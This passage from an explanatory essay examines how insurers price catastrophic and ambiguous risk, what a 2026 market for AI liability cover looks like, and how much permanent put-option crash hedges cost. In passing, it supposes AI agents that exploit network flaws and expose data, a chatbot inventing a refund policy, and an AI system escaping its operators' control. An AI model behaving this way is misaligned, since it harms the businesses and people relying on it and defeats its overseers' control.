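The alpha rule depends on which models the insurer includes. Adding one extreme model to the example could double the capital, and the rule includes no test for whether to add it. Hurricane insurers have many models to choose from. Bradley cites a 2007 assessment by a Florida commission that used 972 models, while a leading modelling firm bases its preferred forecast on 13. There have been too few storms to show which models are best, as the standard record for the American Atlantic coast contains only about 300 hurricanes, about a third of them major.

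Insurers that average their models often give more weight to those that would have predicted past storms well. Bradley objects that averaging makes sense only when models have similar structures, and that the rare storms in the record barely help distinguish good models from bad ones. An average also hides how much the models' estimates differ. But including every conceivable model would push premiums so high that nobody would buy the insurance.

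Bradley proposes choosing models according to how much confidence the decision needs. Scientists first arrange the models in nested sets. The smallest set contains only the best-supported models and gives a precise estimate, such as a 25% chance of a flood, but the scientists have little confidence in it. A larger set might give only a range, such as 20% to 30%, but they can be more confident in it. The decision-maker then chooses how much confidence to require, which may depend on the stakes, and uses the smallest set that provides it. The insurer calculates a price under each model in that set and charges at least the highest.

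Suppose again that there is a 10% chance of a loss each year, and that scientists' best estimate of its average size is $30 million. They have medium confidence that the average lies between $20 million and $40 million, and high confidence that it lies between $10 million and $80 million. With the same ruin limit and cost of capital, the minimum premium is $10.2 million for an insurer that uses the best estimate. It rises to $13.6 million if the insurer requires medium confidence and $27.2 million if it requires high confidence.

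The medium-confidence premium is $1 million higher than the premium under the alpha rule with an alpha of 1, although both rely on the same pessimistic model. Dietz and Walker use that model only to set the capital, and they average the expected loss across models. Bradley uses it to set the capital and to calculate the expected loss.

Bradley's approach is attractive because it distinguishes between decisions that a fixed ruin limit treats alike. The 0.5% limit is the same whether ruin would close a small insurer or bring down a banking system. The approach also separates the scientific question of how well the evidence supports each range from the decision-maker's choice of how cautious to be. But it doesn't determine how much confidence a given stake requires, and the premium in the example nearly triples from the lowest confidence level to the highest. Scientists would also struggle to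 build the nested sets for AI catastrophe, because they have no past catastrophes to test the models against.

Bradley concludes that insurers may be unable to cover the rarest and most dangerous events unless the public sector takes some of the risk. In one example, an insurer that considers three models needs an extra $7 million of capital to cut its chance of ruin from 5% to 0.2%. A reinsurer that is neutral towards ambiguity needs only $5 million for the same protection. At a capital cost of 8%, transferring the risk to the reinsurer would save $160,000 a year. A government might save more, because it may not need to hold the capital.

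### Which parts of the premium apply to a government?

The expected loss applies to a government at least as much as to an insurer. An insurer's figure is usually too low for public decisions because it includes only the claims the insurer would have to pay. A government must also count damage above the policy limits, losses to people without insurance, deaths, and any recession the disaster sets off.

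A government that funds AI safety research also has expenses, such as offices and staff, but these are part of the programme's cost and don't make the danger more worth preventing. Counting them on both sides of the calculation would be a mistake. Some of an insurer's expenses, such as brokers' commissions, have no public equivalent.

The cost of capital is the largest part of the premium in the worked example, and a large, rich country can avoid most of it. An insurer has to hold the money before a disaster because customers would otherwise doubt its promise to pay. A national government can usually borrow after a $100 million flood and repay the debt from taxes over decades, so it doesn't need $100 million in reserve. Where private insurers cover a risk, preventing it would also free some of their capital, and a government could reasonably count that as a benefit.

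Smaller governments have less room to borrow. Jamaica arranged a $200 million catastrophe bond against storms in May 2026, and the Kyrgyz Republic and Tajikistan each arranged an $80 million bond a month earlier, according to Artemis. A single storm can hit much of Jamaica at once, just when the government needs to raise money. Paying a loading makes sense there because the investors are mostly elsewhere and will still have their money after the storm, whereas a worldwide catastrophe would affect the investors too.

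The alpha rule produces an ambiguity loading only when capital has a cost. In the worked example, the expected loss is $3 million whatever the value of alpha, because alpha affects only the amount of capital. A government that funds prevention and holds no reserves would value removing the risk at $3 million a year, before any allowance for risk aversion. The insurer with an alpha of 0.8 would charge $11.9 million to cover the same risk.

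A government could still choose to be averse to ambiguity by giving the pessimistic model more weight when it calculates the expected loss. A weight of 0.8 on model B raises the expected loss by 20%, to $3.6 million, and a weight of 1 raises it by 33%, to $4 million. These additions are about half the size of the insurer's, and no ruin constraint requires them. Dietz and Walker observe that economists usually defend such rules for individuals or social planners, and that it is still unclear whether companies are rational to follow them. The case for public ambiguity aversion must therefore rest on ethics or decision theory, with little support from the behaviour of insurers.

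### Spreading risk over taxpayers

Governments may also be able to ignore ordinary risk aversion. In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that a government should judge most public investments by their expected value alone, because it can divide the risk among so many taxpayers that each one's share is negligible.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the government will have to pay $10 billion, and that it would divide the bill equally among 100 million taxpayers who each have $50,000. Each taxpayer then faces a 1% chance of losing $100, an expected loss of $1. If their utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, each would pay only about a tenth of a cent more than that $1 to avoid the risk. Across all taxpayers, the extra amount totals about $99,000, compared with an expected loss of $100 million.

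The total cost of the risk shrinks as the number of taxpayers grows because the cost of bearing a small risk depends on its variance, which is proportional to the square of its size. Let V be the variance of the whole loss, n the number of taxpayers and A a measure of their risk aversion. Each taxpayer bears 1/n of the loss, so the variance of that share is V/n², and the taxpayer would pay about ½ × A × V/n² to avoid it. Together, all n taxpayers would pay about ½ × A × V/n, so having ten times as many taxpayers reduces the total by 90%.

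Arrow and Lind's argument requires the loss to be unrelated to taxpayers' other income. If the loss tends to come when they are already poor, the total cost of the risk includes another term, A × C, where C is the covariance between the loss and each taxpayer's other income, counted as positive when larger losses coincide with lower income. This term does not contain n, so adding taxpayers does not reduce it. The argument also covers only losses that the government actually shares out. If a flood destroys a family's home and nobody compensates them, they bear the whole loss, however large the population is.

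In a catastrophe that hits everyone at once, there is nobody left to share the loss with. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would take the same fraction of everybody's $50,000. On the same assumption about utility, the most each person would pay to remove the risk is:

| Share of wealth lost | Expected loss per person | Willingness to pay per person | Excess over expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
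| 10% | $50 | $53 | 5% |
| 50% | $250 | $345 | 38% |
| 90% | $450 | $1,138 | 153% |

These amounts don't depend on the country's population. They leave out deaths, and would be higher if people were more risk-averse than the logarithm implies. The excess in the last row is about as large as the loading on a catastrophe bond in 2026, but it has a different cause. It comes entirely from the harm of becoming much poorer, and would remain even if every expert agreed that the probability was 1%.

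Arrow and Lind's argument still applies to the money a government spends on prevention. A $1 billion research programme might achieve nothing, but in a country of 100 million taxpayers each would lose only $10. The government therefore doesn't need to value the programme less because its success is uncertain. It can use the average estimate of how much the programme would reduce the danger and, if the catastrophe would make everyone much poorer, value that reduction at more than the expected loss it prevents.

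## Can an AI catastrophe be insured?

Insurers can cover many ordinary AI losses. A business can buy insurance against mistakes like that of Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy the airline had to honour. Cover for a catastrophe is much harder to find. The largest known policies pay tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while an AI catastrophe could cost hundreds of billions or more.

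### The market in late 2026

For years, most businesses had some AI cover without asking for it, because insurers wrote their standard policies before AI was common and neither included nor excluded it. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). About 20 years ago, insurers found that they were accidentally covering hacking losses in the same way, so they excluded those losses from ordinary policies and sold separate cyber insurance.

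Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent, meaning that policies neither explicitly covered nor excluded it, so insurers were carrying the risk without charging for it. Customers can't be sure that such a policy would pay. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes a company that gives an AI agent access to its network to fix security flaws. If the agent exploits a flaw and exposes sensitive data, there is no conventional hacker, and perhaps not the unauthorised access that most cyber policies describe.

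*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found a public position on only 461 of the 1,430 combinations. The threat was covered in 52.7% of those 461, excluded in 19.7%, and neither explicitly covered nor excluded in 27.5%.

The 52.7% is an upper limit. The researchers counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, but the contract may cover less. They also gave a new product with few customers the same weight as a standard policy that thousands of firms hold. This helps explain how insurers can claim to cover more than half of these combinations while most of their exposure remains silent.

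Eight of the products cover hallucinations, false statements that an AI system presents as fact. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has backed guarantees of AI performance since 2018. Two newer firms, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sell broader liability cover. The *limit*, the most a policy will pay, is $25 million at Armilla and $50 million at AIUC. Leung and colleagues' catalogue gives no premiums for any of the 26 products, and no insurer that sells AI cover has published detailed claims records.

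The companies that build the leading models need much more cover. EconoFact, an economics website, cites a 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI could not buy enough cover for the litigation it might face. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that people familiar with OpenAI's policy put its limit at up to $300 million, though one said it was much lower. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In its IPO filing, Anthropic also warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise.

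Insurers are also starting to remove AI from older policies. In January 2026, the 
data company Verisk, which has a unit that drafts standard American policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. Leung and colleagues found that the published wording of this exclusion directly applies to only 3 of their 55 threats, but a court could read "arising out of" much more broadly. An exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley applies to 39 of the 55.

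It is not yet clear how many policies contain these exclusions. In July, a lawyer said in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) that more insurers were filing with state regulators to use the Verisk forms, but that actual use might not be known until customers renewed their policies. By November, the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability insurance, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Cyber insurers have mostly clarified that their policies still apply when AI is involved. Some are discussing a narrower exclusion for losses that a single model causes at many firms at once.

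### Which tests of insurability does a catastrophe fail?

Leung and colleagues use six criteria, condensed from a 1982 list, to judge whether private insurers can cover a risk. They apply the criteria to the failure of an AI model that many businesses share. The table shows their findings alongside results from the same criteria for an AI-assisted pandemic and for human extinction.

| Criterion | Shared model fails | AI-assisted pandemic | Human extinction |
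|---|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Passes | Unclear, since the attack may be deliberate | Unclear, since it may depend on developers' choices |
| Insurers can assess the probability and size | Partly | Fails | Fails |
| Losses are independent | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The maximum loss is bounded | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The premium is affordable | Fails | Fails for full cover | Fails at any price |
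| Insurance doesn't encourage carelessness or deliberate loss | Passes | Partly | Irrelevant, since the policy could never pay |

A shared model could fail because an update introduces errors, attackers find a flaw in the servers that run it, or a regulator orders it off the market. Three providers account for more than 80% of business use, so thousands of policyholders could suffer losses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company, but could not readily price an AI provider's mistake that spread to many companies.

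Suppose 1,000 firms each buy $25 million of cover, and each has a 1% yearly chance of claiming the full amount. The fair premium is $250,000 a year per firm. If capital costs 8% a year and the insurer must stay solvent in 199 years out of 200, it needs to charge each firm about $267,000 when the failures are independent. If all the firms use the same model and fail together, it needs to charge each about $2.1 million, because it must be able to pay $25 billion at once.

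Some customers might pay a premium that reflected the full shared loss, although Leung and colleagues conclude that none would. The $2.1 million is about eight times the expected loss, and some catastrophe bonds have sold at more than ten times theirs. Raising the $25 billion of capital could be a bigger obstacle than the price, since that is more than twice the record $11.3 billion of catastrophe bonds that insurers issued in the second quarter of 2026. Leung and colleagues are right that the whole market's maximum loss is unbounded because the number of users keeps growing, but a single insurer can bound its own losses by limiting the payout on each policy and the number it sells.

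The shared failure passes the last test because businesses that use a model don't control how its developer builds it. The test would be harder to pass if the developer bought the insurance, since the developer decides how thoroughly to check the model.

The most obvious problem with insuring against an AI-assisted pandemic is the size of the loss. Trout and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States alone. They estimate that private insurers could, with difficulty, cover catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and they treat losses above about $50 billion as practically uninsurable. If a $10 trillion pandemic had a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, the fair premium would be $10 billion a year. By comparison, Munich Re values the entire world market for cyber insurance in 2025 at nearly $15 billion.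 The rule that limits an insurer's chance of ruin to one year in 200 would give customers little protection, because it allows insurers to fail in an event this rare.

A deliberate attack may still be insurable, since insurers cover theft and arson by strangers. But Trout and colleagues expect insurers to struggle to price the criminal use of AI. They cite scholars who found that ransomware insurance made ransomware more profitable, because criminals knew that somebody could pay. This concern seems weaker for a biological attack, since an attacker who wants to kill people doesn't need them to be insured. The larger difficulty is estimating how often people would attempt one and how much AI would help them.

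Insurers could still sell fixed amounts of pandemic cover to hotels or hospitals, because a limit caps what they would have to pay even if total losses ran to trillions of dollars. Nothing similar works for extinction, since nobody would be left to claim. Trout and colleagues accept this, but argue that insuring risks correlated with extinction may help to control them. For example, an insurer that would have to pay if an AI system escaped its operators' control might demand safeguards that also made the worst outcomes less likely.

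### Who could carry the rest?

Trout and colleagues outline four arrangements for losses above what private insurers will carry, and suggest using them together.

The first is an *industry mutual*, a not-for-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. The leading AI companies would insure each other against catastrophes, as American nuclear operators do through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Each member would have a financial reason to watch the others. The mutual could also fund safety research that no company wants to pay for alone because its competitors would benefit too.

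A mutual of leading AI developers would spread the risk much less effectively than a fund for 100,000 homeowners. It would have only a few members, they build similar systems, and a disaster at one could reduce the value of all of them just when the mutual needed their money. The mutual's main advantage would be better supervision. Leung and colleagues think mutual pools are more likely to form first among businesses that use AI in similar ways, with reinsurance for the largest losses.

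Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. But they are expensive and provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. They also need an agreed event that triggers payment. A hurricane bond can use measured wind speed, but AI has no comparable measure. An AI provider's service could be offline for a day and cost its customers little, while a subtle error in a working model could cost them billions. Leung and colleagues say this problem is why there are no AI catastrophe bonds.

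Some researchers hope that the price of such a bond would reveal how likely investors think a catastrophe is. Trout and colleagues doubt it, because AI companies know far more about their systems than investors do, and someone would still have to assess the risk before the bond could be sold. The price would also include the investors' loading, which for hurricane bonds has varied greatly from year to year.

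New liability rules would change who pays. One proposal would make the whole industry pay whatever the responsible company can't, so that victims are compensated and companies have a reason to police each other. Another is *strict liability*, which makes a company pay for certain harms even if nobody proves it was careless. Governments could also make a single company legally responsible for each kind of harm, so that insurers know whose policy must pay.

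Scholars disagree about punitive damages, which courts add to ordinary damages to punish a defendant. Limiting them would make liability easier to insure. Weil wants to expand them so that a company that narrowly avoids a catastrophe pays for the danger it created. Suppose an accident causes $10 million of damage but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion. Ordinary damages would be $10 million, but the expected loss from the catastrophe was $100 million. Weil's approach would charge the company for that expected loss while it can still pay.

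The fourth arrangement is a *state backstop*, a government promise to cover losses above a set amount. The usual model is the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on liability for nuclear accidents. Trout and colleagues describe three layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | About $500 million |
| Second | The nuclear industry collectively | About $13 billion |
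| Third | The government | Losses above that |

After a $20 billion nuclear accident, insurers would pay $0.5 billion, the industry $13 billion and the government the remaining $6.5 billion. Trout and colleagues credit the scheme with persuading private insurers to enter the market and electricity companies to build reactors. They also say it has earned the government a modest net revenue. The American backstop for terrorism insurance is closer to a subsidy, and there is evidence that it has created moral hazard.

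With the same amounts, the first two layers would pay about 0.14% of a $10 trillion loss from an AI-assisted pandemic, leaving the rest to the government. A backstop would then be mostly a promise that taxpayers will compensate each other, and it wouldn't make a pandemic less likely unless the government attached conditions. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could demand security measures and transparency in return for the backstop, or charge premiums. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of whether a model helps with biological or cyber attacks.

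They argue for acting early by pointing to the collapse of terrorism insurance after September 11, which left builders and airlines without the cover their lenders required. They put the cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including only $56 billion for lives and property. An advance promise from the government could prevent a similar collapse after an AI disaster. But by the same estimates, public fear, which insurance alone wouldn't have prevented, caused most of the wider damage. Leung and colleagues expect a state backstop to be the last arrangement to appear, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments and insurers to agree on one.

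### Does an exclusion mean the risk is high?

An insurer might exclude AI because it expects large losses, because claims could arrive together, because it has no past losses to study, or because it can't predict how courts will assign blame. Lyons emphasises how fast losses can multiply and how little history there is. For example, one faulty vision system on a production line could pass thousands of defective products before anybody noticed. But John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" in Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

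Correlation alone can make an insurer refuse coverage. In the example of 1,000 firms, sharing a model raised the premium from $267,000 to $2.1 million, even though each firm's chance of a claim stayed at 1%. An insurer could reasonably cover the firms when they don't share a model and exclude the risk when they do. That exclusion wouldn't show that the shared model was more likely to fail.

Leung and colleagues also found little relation between how often an AI threat occurs and how many products cover it. They compared the products with a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products cover *model drift*, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions change, but the study recorded no incidents of it, though public reports may miss less visible failures like drift. Only three products cover fraud with fake audio or video, the most frequent recent problem.

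Some exclusions have even less to do with probability. Directors' insurance generally won't pay when a company has knowingly exaggerated what its AI can do, because insurers have long refused to cover deliberate misrepresentation. Insurers also exclude some risks from general policies while specialists sell separate cover for them, as happened with cyber insurance.

An exclusion is evidence of danger only to the extent that insurers would be less likely to exclude AI catastrophe if the danger were small. If an insurer would exclude it at a yearly probability of either 1% or 0.01%, its decision can't help a government choose between those figures. Silent cover is not a sign of safety either, since the insurer may never have considered AI. Anthropic's warning to investors is similarly weak evidence, because a company selling shares has a legal reason to list even remote risks.

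### Can insurance make AI safer?

Insurance could still be worth having if it made a catastrophe less likely. Suppose an AI developer has $20 billion of assets and a 0.2% yearly chance of causing $50 billion of damage. A safety measure that halves the chance would reduce expected damage by $50 million a year. But the developer can't lose more than its $20 billion, so the measure is worth only $20 million a year to it, and it won't adopt the measure if it costs $30 million a year. Lawyers call a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause *judgment-proof*.

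Now suppose the law requires the developer to insure the full $50 billion. The measure saves the insurer $50 million a year on average. If the insurer can check that the developer has adopted the measure, it can reduce the premium by up to that amount, and the measure becomes worth buying. If the insurer can't check, it has to charge the same premium whether or not the developer adopts the measure. The developer then gains nothing from the measure and would refuse it even at $10 million, a price it would have paid without insurance.

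Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall when insurers' inspections and discounts prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. The AI industry has several weaknesses that insurers might correct. Developers are racing for market share, each gains from safety research that others fund, and young companies tend to be overconfident. AIUC already ties its policy to an audit against its own safety standard.

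Some historical evidence suggests that insurers can reduce the risks they cover. Insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment that might cause fires. Trout and colleagues also report that industrial injury rates in the United States fell by half between 1926 and 1945, when insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Insurance doesn't explain the whole decline, since technology improved over the same years and the law had already required employers to insure their workers.

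Insurers have also failed at this job. Trout lists cases in which they competed for customers by charging too little, could not coordinate on safety, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information that might increase their liability. Trout and colleagues describe a similar problem in cyber insurance, where lawyers have kept investigators' findings private so that the findings could not be used as evidence of negligence. AI insurers may not be asking enough questions either. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

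Trout therefore opposes a broad requirement for AI companies to carry ordinary insurance, and instead proposes that governments require a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a single specialised mutual insurer. A developer could not satisfy the requirement with an insurer that it owned alone, because that insurer would have little independence to refuse cover or demand changes. Trout has a commercial interest in the market as an employee of AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but AIUC did not fund the research.

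Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers, because customers can't punish the company for those by going elsewhere. Those are also the accidents insurers know least about. Underwriters Laboratories could check its standards against a steady record of electrical fires, but an AI mutual would have to judge safeguards from tests and near misses. It could charge too little for many years before a catastrophe exposed the mistake.

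## What does a permanent hedge against crashes cost?

AI insurers have almost no past losses to learn from. But investors have bought protection against stock market crashes since the 1980s, and their experience shows what it costs to keep such protection for decades.

The main tool for hedging against crashes is the *put option*, a contract that gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, the *strike*, during a set period. *Portfolio Protection*, a guide from the investment adviser Cambridge Associates, gives an example based on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. With the index at 4,000, an investor pays $400 for a three-month put with a strike of 3,400. If the index falls to 3,200, the investor receives $100 for each of the 200 points below the strike, or $20,000. If it stays above 3,400, the put expires worthless. The investor therefore bears the first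 15% of any fall, like a homeowner with a deductible.

A put soon expires, so an investor who wants permanent protection has to keep buying new ones, which is called rolling. *Hedge bleed* is the steady loss from rolling puts during periods when no crash comes.

Suppose a rolling hedge costs 0.5% of a portfolio each year and pays 15% of it in a crash, which has a 2% chance of happening in any year. The expected payout is 0.02 × 15%, or 0.3% a year, so the investor loses 0.2% a year on average. An insurer would call that 0.2% a loading, equal to two thirds of the expected payout. The chance of going twenty years without a payout is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, and the premiums over that time add up to 10% of the portfolio.

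Even so, the investor couldn't be sure that the hedge was overpriced. It would break even if the yearly chance of a crash were 3.3%, and at that rate the investor would have a 51% chance of seeing no crash in twenty years. Good records of option prices cover only about forty years, so any estimate of crash risk based on them depends largely on a few crashes.

### The record since the 1980s

The investment firm AQR reviewed about 35 years of option prices in *Tail Risk Hedging*. Buying puts with strikes below the market price lost money in every decade, according to a passage quoted in The Irrelevant Investor's *How to Protect Your Portfolio* (2020). Those years included the largest one-day crash in history (October 1987), the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 crash of early 2020.

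Cboe, which runs the exchange where S&P 500 options trade, publishes an index that follows a simple rolling hedge. The imaginary investor holds the S&P 500 and each month buys a put with a strike 5% below the market. Cboe's *Portfolio Protection* compares the two in six of the worst quarters for stocks:

| Quarter | S&P 500 | S&P 500 with monthly puts |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2001 | −14.7% | −4.1% |
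| July–September 2002 | −17.3% | −9.1% |
| October–December 2008 | −21.9% | +0.2% |
| July–September 2011 | −13.9% | −8.0% |
| January–March 2020 | −19.6% | 0.0% |
| April–June 2022 | −16.1% | −13.1% |

The list leaves out the last quarter of 1987, although the S&P 500 lost more than a fifth of its value then too.

The puts covered the whole loss in late 2008 and early 2020 but did little in the slower decline of 2022. Villalon explains in *Rebuffed* that each put protects only against a fall of a certain size within a certain period. If the market drops 4% one month and 4% the next, monthly puts that pay only after a 5% fall pay nothing. Six such months would cost the investor 22% of the portfolio, plus the price of six puts. Between 1986 and 2018, the hedged index at one point fell 38.9% from its peak, compared with 50.9% for the S&P 500.

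Over the long run, the puts cost far more than they paid. Bondarenko's *Historical Performance of Put-Writing Strategies* (2019) found that the hedged index returned 6.64% a year from mid-1986 to the end of 2018. The S&P 500 alone returned 9.80% a year, according to Dubach's *Long Volatility Premium*, a review of the debate updated in August 2026. At those rates, $100 grew to about $810 with the puts and about $2,090 without them. Klement's *Against Cassandras* reports that since 2004 the S&P 500 has returned 9.2% a year, compared with 6.6% for investors who added monthly puts and 7.0% for those who added quarterly puts with strikes 10% below the market.

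An investor who fears a crash could also just hold fewer stocks. MSCI's *Did hedging tail risk pay off?* (2020) compared the two approaches in simulations that included both 2008 and early 2020:

| Portfolio | Average yearly return | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| All stocks | 8.3% | 50.6% |
| All stocks, with puts 10% below the market | 5.4% | 43.4% |
| 70% stocks, 30% cash | 6.1% | 38.0% |
| 70% stocks, 30% government bonds | 8.2% | 33.9% |

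The mix with cash earned more than the hedged portfolio and had a smaller worst fall. Bonds did better still, partly because falling interest rates pushed up bond prices over the period.

Villalon, who works at AQR, ran a similar test on the returns of 99 real options-based funds from January 2020 to January 2025. All of them earned less than the S&P 500. He then compared each fund with a mix of stocks and Treasury bills that had the same average exposure to the stock market. About 81% of the funds had a deeper worst fall than their matching mix, and only 14% earned more than it did. Many of these funds sell options as well as buy them, so this test is weaker evidence about pure crash hedges than MSCI's.

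AQR prefers *trend-following*, which means buying assets whose prices have been rising and betting against those whose prices have been falling. Trend-following has earned positive returns over the long run, while puts have lost money. Put strategies gained more than 42% in one month during the COVID-19 crash, by AQR's figures. But puts did worse than trend-following in bad periods that lasted more than about three years, according to AMWatch's *An AQR warning and a 3,612 % return*. Puts can also disappoint in shorter declines if prices fall slowly. AQR reported that many option hedges disappointed in 2022, while trend-following did very well. Trend-following is only a partial substitute for puts, though, because it depends on a trend forming first and so can't help much in a one-day crash.

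### Can a losing hedge raise growth?

Universa Investments sells crash hedges and has Nassim Taleb, the author of *The Black Swan*, as an adviser. The firm argues that a hedge should be judged by its effect on the compound growth rate of the whole portfolio, and that critics are wrong to judge it by its own returns. A portfolio that falls 50% has to double to recover, so an investor who avoids part of the fall needs a much smaller gain to recover, and can also use the hedge's payout to buy stocks while they are cheap.

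The earlier example shows that this can work. Suppose a crash halves the value of the stocks, and ignore all other gains and losses. Without the hedge, the portfolio shrinks by an average of 1% a year, and with it by 1.2%. To find the compound rate, we average the logarithms of the possible outcomes:

- Without the hedge: 0.02 × ln(0.5) = −0.01386
- With the hedge: 0.98 × ln(0.995) + 0.02 × ln(0.645) = −0.01368

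In the long run, the hedged portfolio shrinks by 1.36% a year instead of 1.38%, even though the hedge loses money on average. If a crash takes only 40%, the hedge increases the compound loss from 1.02% a year to 1.07%. Universa's argument is therefore correct in principle, but it depends on how deep the crash is and what the hedge costs. The argument is also a form of risk aversion, because an investor who maximises compound growth makes the same choices as one whose utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, like the homeowners in the earlier examples.

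Universa's main evidence is a hypothetical portfolio with 3.33% in its hedge and the rest in the S&P 500. Institutional Investor's *The Inside Story of CalPERS Untimely Tail Hedge Unwind* reports that this portfolio grew by 11.5% a year from March 2008 to early 2020. In March 2020 it gained 0.4% while the S&P 500 lost 12.4%. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on a similar portfolio that grew by 12.3% a year in the ten years to February 2018, which Dubach notes beat the S&P 500. Advisor Perspectives (2020) concluded that Taleb was right and AQR was wrong.

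The most famous figure in this argument is the 4,144% return Universa reported for the first quarter of 2020. It must be a return on a sum smaller than 3.33% of a portfolio, the share used for the hedge in Universa's own illustration. It may be a return on the money spent on puts at the time. If 3.33% of a portfolio had grown by 4,144%, it would have added 138% to the portfolio's value. In the illustration, the hedge did little more than cancel the March losses, which implies that the 3.33% grew by roughly 370% that month.

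It is also hard to tell whether other investors could repeat Universa's results, because the firm doesn't publish the details of its trades. The long record of simple puts shows that limiting losses is not enough to raise growth. The 6.64% and 9.80% are both compound rates over a period in which the S&P 500 once fell by half. If Universa did better, it must have bought cheaper protection or sold it at better times.

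Investors can sell puts at better times than expiry, but a strategy of selling early still lost money in one test. In June 2020, the investment firm Newfound Research (2020) objected that many negative studies assume that investors hold every put until it expires. A put's price jumps during a panic, so an owner who sells early can profit from the fear of a further fall, even if that fall never comes. The following month, Newfound Research (2020) published a test of nine-month puts that the investor replaced every month. Despite large gains in 2008 and March 2020, the strategy lost 2.3% a year before fees and trading costs.

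### Why do puts lose money?

A put gains value when stocks fall and loses value when they rise, so buying one is partly a bet against the stock market. Stocks rise on average, so that bet loses money even if the put is fairly priced. Patrick Kazley of One River Asset Management argued in October 2025 that this explains most, and perhaps almost all, of the money lost by holding puts over time. According to Alpha Architect, Kazley adds enough stocks to cancel the bet and then measures the remaining return. He finds that it was positive over about 40 years.

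According to Cboe's *Benchmark Indices Series* (2021), the index with monthly puts moved less than 0.75% for each 1% move in the market. An investor with 75% in the S&P 500 and 25% in cash would have had a similar exposure. If cash earned 3% a year, that investor would have earned about 8.1% a year up to 2018, compared with 9.8% for the S&P 500 and 6.6% for the hedged index. By this rough estimate, lower exposure to stocks explains a little more than half of the 3.2-point gap between the two indexes, and the other 1.5 points look like a charge for the protection itself.

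Researchers usually attribute this charge to the *variance risk premium*, the profit that option sellers make, on average, because the market fluctuates less than traders expect. Option prices reflect those expectations, so buyers overpay if the market turns out calmer. Dubach reports that from 1990 to 2018, option prices implied average fluctuations of 19.3% a year, while the actual figure was 15.1%.

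The premium on American stocks seems to have shrunk. Heston and Todorov studied options on twenty kinds of futures contract from 2006 to 2020 and found a significant premium for most of them, but not for the S&P 500. That period included two large crashes, which favoured option buyers.

*Risk Preferences Implied by Synthetic Options* (Dew-Becker and Giglio, 2023) offers an explanation for the change. It calculates the returns on *synthetic options*, which imitate real ones by trading the underlying stocks. To imitate a put, an investor sells stocks as the market falls and buys them back as it rises. Synthetic options protected against crashes, and their monthly returns had a correlation of more than 90% with those on real options. After subtracting the effect of exposure to the stock market, Dew-Becker and Giglio found that synthetic options had lost nothing on average since 1926. Real options,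 whose monthly record starts in 1987, had lost a lot, but their losses began to disappear around 2010.

If investors were willing to pay heavily for crash protection, both kinds of option should have lost money. Dew-Becker and Giglio think real options were expensive because of the dealers who sold them. After selling a put, a dealer limits the risk by selling stock index futures as the market falls. During the 1987 crash, those futures at times traded 20% below the index, which would have made hedging very expensive. In the autumn of 2008, the gap never exceeded about 5%. As hedging became cheaper and safer, dealers could charge less. So the old price of a put, like the premium on a hurricane policy, included a large payment for the seller's own costs.

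Their results conflict with Kazley's for the years before 2010, since they also removed the bet against stocks but still found large losses. For later years, both find that little of the extra charge remains. Put sellers' returns weakly support this. Cboe's index of put selling returned 9.54% a year up to 2018, nearly matching the S&P 500. In the ten years to September 2025, it returned only 8.0% a year, according to Cboe (2025). Yearly figures from the same source imply that the S&P 500 returned about 13% a year from 2015 to 2024. The strong market explains some of the difference, because a put seller earns a fixed premium however far stocks rise.

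Most of the firms in this debate have a commercial interest in it. Universa sells hedges, AQR sells trend-following funds, and One River sells the kind of strategy that Kazley recommends. In RCM Alternatives' *SuperCars, Salad, and Sumo Wrestlers* (2026), Kazley discusses how psychological biases keep investors from buying enough of that strategy. Cboe earns fees when people trade options, and it describes its put indices more favourably than AQR would. The evidence from Dew-Becker and Giglio deserves more weight because they are academics and their synthetic options cover nearly a century.

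### The hedge that CalPERS dropped

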